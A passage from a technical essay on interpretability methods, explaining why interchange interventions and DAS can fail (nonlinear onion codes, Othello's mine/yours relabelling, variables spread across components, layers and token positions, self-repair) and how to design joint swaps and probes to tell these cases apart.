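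However, both of Wurgaft and colleagues' routes end at the same point. An interchange intervention that copies the whole subspace goes directly to that endpoint, which the network reached on the source input. Curvature alone therefore can't explain a flat IIA if the swap covers the whole subspace.

The causal model can be wrong even if the circular representation exists. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama solves problems about cyclic concepts with base-10 addition. If so, swapping the starting day could work in early layers, while a later swap that assumes movement around a circle could fail.

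### Distance from a centre

A code based on distance is harder to swap. Suppose a point's angle gives the day and its distance from the centre gives a separate quantity, and we want to change that quantity but keep the day. The base is at (1, 0), with distance 1, and the source is at (0, 3), with distance 3, so the correct result is (3, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (0, 0), copying the second gives (1, 3), and copying both gives (0, 3), which has the right distance but the wrong day.

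Swapping the whole plane would work if the network used only the distance. If it also uses the angle, we have to convert to polar coordinates first, which is a nonlinear map.

The nearest real example is in GPT-2, where Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the circles varies with an "intensity" direction. They suggest picturing the overall shape as a cone. On a cone, height and radius grow together, so a linear probe could read intensity from the height. Swapping only the height would leave the radius unchanged and move the point off the cone. We would need to test separately whether the model responds to the height, the radius or both.

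### Onion codes in recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) contains the clearest case of a nonlinear encoding in a trained network. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, then a marker, and had to repeat the sequence. During the repetition, each output was fed back as the next input.

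This design rules out distribution across layers. Between reading the sequence and repeating it, the network stores all its information about the sequence in one vector, so an intervention on that vector can't miss a copy somewhere else.

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesised that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learns both the rotation and which dimensions belong to which position. A swap counted as a success only if the network then produced the whole predicted sequence. When this failed for most network sizes, they tried variables that each held a pair of neighbouring tokens. The last row of the table shows a third method, designed for the code they eventually found. All figures are averages over five training runs.

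| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on the task | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DAS, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| DAS, neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tailored intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At size 256, a change of variable raised the score from 0.18 to 0.97. The encoding was linear, but the first causal model used the wrong variables. At sizes 48 and 64, neither choice of variable worked.

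To check whether DAS could work in such small vectors, they then trained networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input, which encourages a different solution. At size 64, swaps of neighbouring pairs now scored 0.95, so DAS could find linear subspaces in a vector of that size. At size 48, the best DAS score was only 0.18, but those networks did the task poorly, so the control is less informative at that size.

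The explanation came from the gates, which control how much of each new token the network writes into its state. In the largest network, different gates closed sharply at different times, giving each position its own dimensions. In the network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually together, so the network wrote each token into the same dimensions as the one before, but at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network recovers the sequence by peeling off one token at a time.

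A single number can show how it works. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and multiply each new token by 0.4 times the previous scale. This is the ratio that Csordás and colleagues used in a toy model. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$$

The total is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting its contribution of 1 leaves −0.24, so the second token is B. Subtracting its contribution of −0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is A. This works because each token's contribution is larger in magnitude than those of all later tokens combined. The GRU uses its fed-back output to determine which contribution to remove next.

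To change the second token from B to A, we add $0.4 \times (1 - (-1)) = 0.8$, and the new total of 1.56 decodes as A, A, A. A linear swap can't make this change, because there is only one coordinate and copying it replaces the whole sequence. Real onion codes use many dimensions, but every position uses the same ones, so swapping the whole subspace also transfers the whole sequence.

The tailored intervention works in the same way. It subtracts a learned vector for the old token and adds one for the new token, both multiplied by a scale that depends on the position:

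$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Here $h$ is the state vector, $s_j$ holds the learned scales for position $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. The swap looks linear because it only adds a vector. The nonlinear step is identifying the token currently at position $j$, which requires peeling off all the earlier ones. The experimenters avoided this step by supplying the old token themselves.

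Across all sizes, the intervention was right about 90% of the time. Removing the learned exponential and linear scaling cut accuracy at size 64 from 87% to 21%, so the scales matter. But the intervention also scored 0.94 at size 1,024, where DAS had found separate linear subspaces, so its success doesn't prove that a code is nonlinear. The case for a nonlinear code at size 64 depends on three results together: DAS failed with two choices of variable, DAS worked in a control of the same size, and an intervention based on scale succeeded.

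Even a general nonlinear probe mostly failed to read these codes. At size 64, a small neural network trained to read out the whole sequence at once was right 4% of the time, compared with 1% for a linear probe. A probe built to read and remove one token at a time reached 97%.

Csordás and colleagues think the small networks use an onion code because they lack room for anything else. Thirty symbols in nine positions need 270 distinguishable directions, but an onion code needs only 30 directions at nine scales. The same pressure may exist in large language models, which track far more features than they have dimensions. However, an onion code has to be unpacked in order, which suits a repetition task but not a model that needs to look up any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers.

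### The Othello board and the wrong variable

An encoding can also look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. The best-known case began when Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. They gave the network neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

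Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. When Li and colleagues changed the network's internal state until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. The network seemed to both store and use the board in a nonlinear form.

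Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had already predicted that the probe was doing a computation on top of a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the code itself was nonlinear. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* recounts this disagreement and how a single neuron helped settle it. On odd-numbered moves, the neuron responded when one square was white and another was black. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the opposite colours. Black and white take turns, and the network predicts moves for both, so the neuron was tracking which discs belonged to the player about to move.

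With labels of "mine" and "yours" in place of "black" and "white", a linear probe worked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report these accuracies at the best layer:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

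*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern, even in a version of the network with only one layer.

Interventions also supported the new labels. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. This method averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the older method, which used the nonlinear probe, and 2.72 with no intervention.

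Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe had combined two linear features: which colour the network was playing, and whether a disc belonged to that player. This is our two-coordinate example in a real network. Let $z_1$ be +1 if the disc is the network's and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let $z_2$ be +1 if the network is playing black and −1 if it is playing white. The product $z_1z_2$ is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one.

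Suppose an interchange intervention on disc colour copies the mine-or-yours direction from the source to the base. If the same colour is to move in both games, the disc takes the source's colour and the swap succeeds. If different colours are to move, it takes the opposite colour and the swap fails. Averaged over random pairs of games, IIA would be about 0.5, although the network encodes everything it needs linearly. Splitting the pairs by whether the same colour is to move in both games would reveal this, because the same-colour pairs would score near 1 and the others near 0.

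Gurnee and colleagues had a similar experience with line breaks. Their early probing and patching made little progress, and they later realised they had been looking for quantities the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

Many nonlinear codes look linear after a change of variable, so the label "nonlinear" may reflect our choice of variable rather than a property of the network. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a physics model with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear code for distance, but a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity the model needs for the law of gravity. Swaps can help us choose between such descriptions. If a new variable gives high IIA with linear swaps, and the network's behaviour makes sense in terms of it, the new variable is the better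 description. Csordás and colleagues tried only two new variables for the smallest GRUs, and neither worked.

### How common nonlinear encodings are

Small networks can learn nonlinear encodings, but it is much less clear how often large language models do. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that there was "no known example" of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly. They described the circles found by Engels and colleagues as multi-dimensional linear features. For Othello, they cited both the original result and the linear reinterpretation.

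*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, May 2026) provides a possible counterexample. Kim trained an invertible neural network as the alignment map for a feature that affects whether a chat model refuses a request. Changing one mapped coordinate at one site had a strong effect on two models, while a linear map trained in the same way had almost none. The nonlinear intervention worked best in the middle layers and did little in the early ones, so the map could not produce the effect at every layer.

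Kim's result is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't yet establish a nonlinear encoding, because there are other possible explanations. Kim changed only one coordinate, and a one-coordinate linear swap would also fail on a circle that a two-coordinate swap could handle. Kim's main text reports no control on a network with random weights. The linear map may also have failed partly because it edited only one site, since older linear methods have comparable effects on the same behaviour if they edit many.

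*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that networks consist largely of linear operations, so later layers can easily use features that lie along linear directions. But a model with more features than dimensions may have to make some of them share directions or lie on curves. The paper calls the claim that every feature is linear "almost certainly false", but concludes that linear directions approximate many features well.

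The lack of confirmed examples is weak evidence, because few people have looked for nonlinear codes with causal methods, as Csordás and colleagues complain.

A nonlinear encoding can explain flat IIA in a transformer only if the encoding stays nonlinear at every layer. If some layer computed the product $c$ and wrote it in its own direction, the residual stream would carry it forward, and DAS should be able to swap it until a later layer had used it. For IIA to stay flat, the network must either never write $c$ separately or always keep it mixed with something else. If the network computes the answer directly from $z_1$ and $z_2$, it is hard to say that it uses $c$ as a variable at all. For a pretrained transformer, then, a wrong variable or too small an intervention size is a likelier explanation than a nonlinear encoding, and both are easier to test.

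## How distribution hides a variable, and how joint swaps reveal it

Spreading a variable over many layers cannot hide it from every possible swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, if the two inputs have the same length, replacing the whole residual stream at every token position of one layer with the source's reproduces the source's output exactly. This holds however many layers took part in the computation.

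### Replacing a whole layer

Write $X^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at all token positions after layer $\ell$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out the equations for a language model with 7 billion parameters, and in them each layer's only input is the residual stream just before it. We can therefore treat all the layers after $\ell$ as a single function $G_\ell$:

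$$\text{output} = G_\ell\left(X^{(\ell)}\right)$$

If we replace the base's state $X_b^{(\ell)}$ with the source's state $X_s^{(\ell)}$, the network outputs $G_\ell(X_s^{(\ell)})$, the same output it gave on the source. Earlier layers may have written the carry in several pieces, but later layers can use only the pieces still in $X^{(\ell)}$, and the swap replaces all of them.

The argument applies only to a single forward pass. When a transformer generates a multi-token answer, it normally stores some attention results for earlier tokens and reuses them. After a swap at layer 10, the stored results for layers 1 to 10 still come from the base, and they can influence every answer token after the first.

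The guarantee also provides little evidence about whether one variable can be separated from the rest. In the addition example, a whole-layer swap gives 77 instead of the predicted 32. Mueller (2024) similarly notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the residual vector may be a causal bottleneck, through which everything has to pass, but is hard to interpret because it is so coarse.

For swaps of part of the state, the argument implies only that each layer's state contains everything that will influence the output, not that some part of it holds only the carry. If we change the carry at one position, the base's digits are still in place, and a later layer may recompute the old carry from them.

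### Ways to spread a variable

Whether a partial swap fails depends on how the network spreads the variable:

| How the network spreads the variable | Swap that can miss it | Swap that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Several components each write part of it | One component's output | The outputs of enough writers, or the residual stream after the last one |
| Several token positions hold copies | One position | All those positions at one layer |
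| The network uses it, then computes it again for a later use | Its subspace at any one layer | Its subspaces at both depths |
| Backup components restore it after a change | The main component's output | The main component and its backups, or the residual stream after the backups |

Reading a variable at several depths doesn't by itself make a layer sweep flat. If the network writes the carry once, at layer 5, and uses it at layers 10 and 20, a swap at layer 7 changes what both later layers read. IIA would be high between layers 5 and 10, but it might fall after that because a swap at layer 15 comes too late to affect layer 10.

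The sweep can be flat if the network recomputes the variable between the two uses. Suppose the network writes the carry at layer 5 and uses it with the tens digits at layer 10. At layer 15 it recomputes the carry from the units digits, writes it in a different direction, and uses this copy at layer 20. Suppose also that the answer changes only if both uses involve the new carry.

A swap at layer 7 doesn't change the base's digits, so layer 15 recomputes the base's carry from them. A swap at layer 17 changes the later copy, but layer 10 has already used the earlier one. We can't fix this by copying layer 10's result from the source, because that result also depends on the source's tens digits. Only swapping the carry at both layers gives the predicted answer. This is distribution across layers in the strict sense, and it requires the network to compute the carry twice.

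Probes at layers 7 and 17 would both decode the carry even if the network had written it only once and left it in the residual stream.

### A majority vote among five components

A simpler example shows why swaps of single components can fail while swaps of the residual stream succeed. Suppose five components each add +1 or −1 along the same direction of the residual stream, and a later component outputs "yes" if the total is positive. All five always add the same value, which is +1 on the base and −1 on the source.

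| Votes copied from the source | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | yes |
| 1 | +3 | yes |
| 2 | +1 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | no |
| 4 | −3 | no |
| 5 | −5 | no |

Swapping one or two component outputs changes nothing, and swapping any three flips the answer. If the base and the source agree in half of all input pairs, swapping one or two components gives an IIA of 0.5, the same as with no swap, and swapping three or more gives 1. A researcher who tested each of the five components alone and all ten pairs of components would get an IIA of 0.5 in all 15 tests, even though these components fully determine the answer.

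Now put the five components in layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and swap the vote direction of the residual stream instead. This replaces the running total, and the remaining components then add the base's votes:

| Swap after layer | Source votes in the total | Base votes added later | Final total | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | +3 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
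| 20 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 1 |

If a variable is hard to swap only because several components write it, a single swap in the residual stream should work after the last of them has written and before anything reads the result. If DAS still performs at chance there but can find other variables at the same site, then distribution across components doesn't explain the failure.

A sweep can miss that gap if it records the residual stream only at the ends of layers. Suppose the five voting components are attention heads in layer 12, and the MLP in the same layer counts their votes. The votes haven't been written by the end of layer 11, and the MLP has already counted them by the end of layer 12, so the swap has to be made between the attention component and the MLP. The components might also write their votes at different token positions, and then a swap at any one position would replace only some of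 the votes.

A graded score would have revealed the voters much sooner. Each copied vote changes the total by 2, so if the total determines the model's preference between the two answers, swapping one component reduces that preference by 40%.

### Overdetermination

Graded scores also fail if the effect saturates. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither appears to matter in a test that removes one rock at a time.

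In the neural version, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. Together they push it only slightly higher, so changing either one has little effect. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. A backup component is a case of preemption, and we can find it by disabling the main component and testing the others again. With simultaneous causes there is no main component to start from, so Mueller recommends searching over sets of components.

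Suppose two components each hold a copy of a true-or-false variable, and the network treats the variable as true if either copy is true. Unlike with the majority vote, the effect of swapping one copy then depends on the direction of the swap. Swapping "true" into a base where the variable is false changes the answer, but swapping "false" into a base where it is true does not, because the other copy is still true. On random pairs, the swap fails only when the base is true and the source is false, which is a quarter of the pairs, so IIA is 0.75 rather than a flat 0.5. Splitting the pairs by direction would reveal this kind of redundancy.

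Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were examples of preemption. When several components do the same job, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable share. We should therefore be cautious about using overdetermination to explain a sweep in which even a graded score doesn't change.

### Self-repair

Later components can also counteract a swap, which researchers call self-repair. Most of the evidence for it comes from ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative.

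McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that self-repair is common in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer's logit (the score that determines a token's probability). Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They named this the Hydra effect.

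Repair on that scale could keep a successful swap from raising IIA. Suppose the model prefers the base's answer by 2 logits, and a swap would move this to −2 if later layers didn't respond. If they undo 70% of the change, the preference moves by only 1.2, to +0.8, and the answer stays the same. In this example, any repair above 50% keeps the old answer. A graded score would still show the 60% drop in preference.

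But repair can vary a lot around its average. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. Repair was incomplete and differed greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect. If swaps trigger equally uneven repair, some swaps would still change the answer, and IIA would probably be a little above the floor.

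Rushing and Nanda also found that perhaps 30% of the repair came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so dividing by its size amplifies what is left. An interchange intervention replaces one natural vector with another of similar size, so this part of the repair should matter less.

Backup heads explain some of the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-known example in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a drink, the model has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name, and eight others act as backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution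 rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately.

To check that the backups were responding to the loss of these particular heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task, and overall change to the output. After each removal, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each had become. Removing the true main heads put the backups near the top, with a ranking score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the matched sets gave an average score of 0.40.

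Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such components switch on at all. They argue that the components are always pushing against the main signal, and that ablation merely relieves the pressure. Their evidence is especially relevant here because they used swaps. Four language models judged factual statements true or false, and Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of one or two core neurons with their values on a matching statement of the opposite kind. They describe the strength of the intervention by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for no change, 0 for the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 for a full swap. Within that range, a later component's contribution to the verdict is roughly a straight line:

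$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component works against the core neurons. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses well, which is evidence against a component that stays inactive until the signal disappears.

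Swapping the core neurons removed 53% to 57% of the total preference for the right verdicts in all four models. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the preference fell from 9.50 to 4.38. The average preference still favored the original verdict, so these neurons could score poorly on IIA even though they carry more than half of the effect. If the compensating response is always present, it would also occur in an ordinary run on the source, so it shouldn't stop a complete swap from working. This swap falls short because other components still carry the base's verdict.

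Ahmad and colleagues present their straight line as the single explanation of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely to exist. They tested it on one main task and on the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of ten heads fitted it. These tests are too narrow to support a general explanation of self-repair, but they show that compensation occurs in swaps as well as in ablations. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

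Layers also correct each other when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to what the previous layer wrote. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The correction varies by direction. If the next layer responds to a small change $\Delta$ along some direction by adding $\mu\Delta$, the change that remains is $(1+\mu)\Delta$. Among the main directions that a layer writes, many had $\mu$ near −1, so the next layer removed the change almost completely. Others had $\mu$ near 0.5, so the change grew by about half.

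A swap along a direction with $\mu$ near −1 would last for only one layer. The next layer could still use the new value before removing it, so a sweep that tests every layer might detect an effect that one testing every fourth layer would miss. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. If so, a network might also remove a swapped carry that conflicts with the base input's digits, but they did not test this.

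### Copies at several token positions

A striking recent failure of single swaps involves distribution over token positions. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. Each prompt contained five worked examples of a task, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it, followed by a new input. Probes at the end of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy.

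Cheng and Zhang then took a prompt for one task and replaced the vector at one position with the average vector from ten prompts for another task. A swap counted as a success if the model performed the second task on the new input. They tried the swap at the last token of the examples and at the first token of the new input, and the success rate was 0% at all 28 layers.

Replacing several positions at once gave a very different result. In this case the prompt showed examples of repeating a word, and the swapped vectors came from prompts about capital letters:

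| Vectors replaced at layer 8 | Model wrote the word in capitals |
|---|---|
| All tokens in the examples | 96% |
| Only the answers in the examples | 94% |
| Only the inputs in the examples | 0% |
| Only the last example | 0% |

The successful swaps all took place at one layer, so they show that the information was spread over positions, not layers. The same kind of swap worked much less well at layer 12 and hardly at all by layer 16.

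The pattern resembles a vote, because the model combines information from the five examples through attention, and changing one example leaves four that still show the old task. Replacing one to three positions had no effect, replacing ten succeeded 10% of the time, and replacing all of them succeeded about 90% of the time.

The 96% figure comes from an unusually favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang's text reports 0% success for three controls: vectors from random sources, random noise, and correct vectors in shuffled positions. Their table, however, shows 55% success with shuffled positions for the favourable pair, compared with 95% in the correct order. Much of the effect therefore didn't depend on which vector went in which position.

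Copying whole vectors at every example token is also close to giving the model a new set of examples. It shows that the model uses those positions but doesn't isolate a variable that represents the task. To isolate one, we would need to swap a small subspace at each position and leave the rest of the examples unchanged.

Finally, the single-position tests left out the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Other research on the same model suggests that this position matters. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used prompts without examples and added learned amounts to a few coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, only at the last token. With 64 coordinates, which they call neurons, Llama's average accuracy rose from 2% to 89% on one group of tasks and from 28% to 98% on another. This was easier than what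 Cheng and Zhang attempted, because the prompts contained no examples of a different task, but it shows that intervening at a single position can be enough to make the model perform a task.

### When one layer is enough

Ernst and colleagues also compared interventions spread over many layers with those restricted to one layer, a third of the way through the model. Spreading them over layers gave much better accuracy with fewer than 64 neurons, but one layer was enough with 64 or more.

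A variable can therefore seem to be spread across several layers when it is only spread across several coordinates at one layer. A researcher who compares swapping one coordinate at a single layer with swapping one coordinate at each of 20 layers changes both the number of layers and the total number of coordinates. If the second intervention works better, we can't tell which change was responsible.

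These interventions were additions that pushed every prompt towards the same task, whereas a swap has to give each base the value from its own source. They also show what is sufficient to produce a behaviour, which may differ from how the model normally produces it. Still, Ernst and colleagues found that the best strength for one neuron could depend on the strength of another in a different layer. Testing neurons separately would miss such interactions.

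Networks that perform equally well can still differ in how many parts carry a variable. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. They then swapped every possible set of units between runs and looked for the smallest set that transferred the variable more than 90% of the time.

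| Smallest sufficient set | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 |
| 3 units | 19 |
| 4 units | 1 |

No single unit was enough in any of the 30 networks, so a sweep over single units would never have passed the 90% threshold. However, these units all belong to one state vector, so the variable is distributed within a site. The swaps also used the original units without a learned rotation. As the 20-degree example showed, a variable can occupy one direction and still involve several units, so DAS might have needed fewer coordinates.

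The same paper reports swaps of attention heads in ten copies of Pythia-160m, a 12-layer language model, trained with different random seeds. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on the task with Mary and John. Swapping one head was enough in two copies, two heads in four copies, and three heads in three. In the remaining copy, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

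The best single head transferred the answer in 99.4% of cases in one copy and 23.6% in another. The base and source in each pair had different answers, so a swap that did nothing would have scored 0, well below even the lower figure. Division of labour between heads greatly lowered the best single head's score, but it didn't make the sweep flat.

### Designing a joint-swap experiment

During one run on the base input, a joint swap replaces parts of the model's state at several sites with values recorded from a single unmodified run on the source input. DAS can train the subspaces for all the sites together.

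We should choose which sites to swap together based on how we suspect the variable is distributed. If it may be copied at several positions, we swap the activations at those positions in one layer. If several components may each write part of it, we swap their outputs. If the network may compute it twice, we swap its subspace at two or more layers.

A joint swap has more freedom than a single one, so it may score higher for reasons unrelated to the variable. To make the comparison fair, we can give each condition the same number of trained parameters. Suppose there are eight candidate sites, each with a vector of 4,096 dimensions. Every coordinate that we swap needs a trained direction of 4,096 numbers:

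| Condition | Possible choices of sites | Coordinates per site | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 8 | 8 | 32,768 |
| Two sites | 28 | 4 | 32,768 |
| All eight sites | 1 | 1 | 32,768 |

If swapping eight coordinates at any one site fails, but swapping one coordinate at each of eight sites succeeds, the number of parameters can't explain the difference. However, a variable that needs two coordinates at every site, such as a day represented on a circle, would fail the joint swap in the bottom row. The joint swap is therefore worth repeating with more coordinates per site, with the single-site swap given the same larger total.

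Two searches with the same number of parameters may not be equally flexible, since the network applies nonlinear steps between swaps at different layers. The joint search therefore also needs the random-weight and shuffled-output controls from the BERT experiment.

Random-site controls test whether the location matters. We can use the same number of sites and coordinates, but choose the sites at random from those at similar depths. Ideally, swapping whole vectors at the control sites disturbs the output about as much as at the chosen sites, as with the matched sets that Gong and colleagues used. If random sites do as well as the chosen ones, the experiment hasn't located the variable.

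The best of 28 pairs of sites scores well partly by luck, like the best layer in a sweep, so its final score should again come from fresh input pairs. The problem is worse in a large search. When He and colleagues searched for sufficient sets of heads in Pythia, they also recorded claims that one head fewer would be enough. These claims were false for every set the search proposed, yet the search's own estimates supported 151 of the 855.

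Testing every combination is rarely possible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 sets of three. If five of those heads voted as in the example above, a random set of three would contain only voting heads about once in 49,000 tries. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which changes the set one step at a time and keeps the best result. But a greedy search on IIA that starts from single sites would stall in the voting example, because neither the first swap nor the second changes any answers. A better search starts with all the candidate sites and removes them one at a time until the effect disappears, or uses a graded score, which rises with every vote.

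A graded score can also separate divided labour from redundancy. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the effects of swapping sites A and B separately, and $E_{AB}$ is the effect of swapping both, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

Swapping either of two voters alone changes the total by 2, and swapping both changes it by 4, so the interaction is 0 because each vote adds to the total separately. A large positive interaction means that one site compensates when only the other is swapped, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

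The joint score still has to exceed the copy-everything floor, which is the score we get by replacing the whole state. Replacing the whole state gives the source's answer whether or not we have found the variable, and a joint swap comes closer to doing this as we add sites. Swapping many sites can also create combinations of values that the network never produces on ordinary inputs.

### Swaps that overwrite each other

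Joint swaps over layers have another problem if they copy whole vectors, because the later swap erases the earlier one's effect at the same position. Suppose we replace the full residual stream at one position after layer 10 and again after layer 11. The first replacement changes what layer 11 computes at that position, but the second discards the result and inserts the source's vector, just as it would have if we had left layer 10 alone.

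A swap after layer 10 can still affect later tokens, because attention in layer 11 can carry information from the swapped vector to them. The last position of a prompt has no later tokens, so a joint swap of the full vector there after every layer from 10 to 20 gives the same output as one swap after layer 20. If that joint swap fails, we learn nothing new about distribution across layers.

Swapping component outputs avoids the problem, because each output is a separate addition to the residual stream, and replacing a later one doesn't erase an earlier one. Swapping a small subspace at each layer can also work, because the later swap overwrites only that subspace and keeps anything the layers in between wrote in other directions. In the example with two copies of the carry, the swap at layer 7 changes what layer 10 writes, and that change survives when we swap the second copy at layer 17.

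## What probes can and cannot separate

Probes are much easier to run than joint swaps, since they need only labelled inputs and recorded hidden states. Probe scores can't establish why a set of swaps failed, but some patterns of scores fit one explanation better than the other.

### Three kinds of probe

A useful design trains three kinds of probe on the same inputs: a linear probe at each layer, a small nonlinear probe at each layer (usually a neural network with one hidden layer), and a linear probe whose input is the vectors from several layers joined end to end. If swaps fail everywhere, we would expect roughly these scores:

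| How the network holds the variable | Linear probe, one layer | Nonlinear probe, one layer | Linear probe, joined layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear code at every layer | Near its floor | Much better than linear | May beat any one layer |
| Different parts at different layers | Partly successful | Similar to linear | Beats any one layer |
| Full copies at several layers | Strong | Similar to linear | No better than one layer |

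The last two rows are both forms of distribution across layers, but joining layers should help with only one of them. That form should be uncommon in the residual stream, where the parts accumulate unless a later layer erases them.

If a linear probe reads the carry almost perfectly at a layer where every swap fails, that is evidence against a purely nonlinear encoding, because the carry is available there in linear form. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the network could use a nonlinear copy instead of the linear one.

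The linear probe may also be doing the addition itself. If a state encodes both units digits linearly, the probe can add them and check whether the total exceeds 9.5, so it would score 100% even if the network never computed a carry. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes a similar problem with bracket nesting depth, which is the number of brackets opened minus the number closed. A linear probe can compute this depth from any state that contains those two counts.

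If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one at some layer, that is evidence for a nonlinear encoding there. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues made this comparison in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), using sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly and nonlinear probes did no better, so the researchers concluded that the encoding was linear.

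However, a nonlinear probe can also show a large gain by computing the variable from linear features. In Othello, the nonlinear probe that read black and white discs was probably combining two such features. We can check for this by training the same probe on only linear readouts of the suspected ingredients, such as the two units digits. If it does just as well, the probe, rather than the model, could be computing the variable. The absence of a gain doesn't rule out a nonlinear encoding either, since a general nonlinear probe mostly failed to read the onion codes in small recurrent networks.

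### Why a gain from joining layers is ambiguous

It is tempting to treat a gain from joining layers as a sign of distribution. If we probe all token positions, however, the later layers can't contain any information about the variable that the earliest one lacks. The network computes the full state $X^{(m)}$ of a later layer from the full state $X^{(\ell)}$ of an earlier one, so

$$I\left(V;\,X^{(\ell)}, X^{(m)}\right) = I\left(V;\,X^{(\ell)}\right)$$

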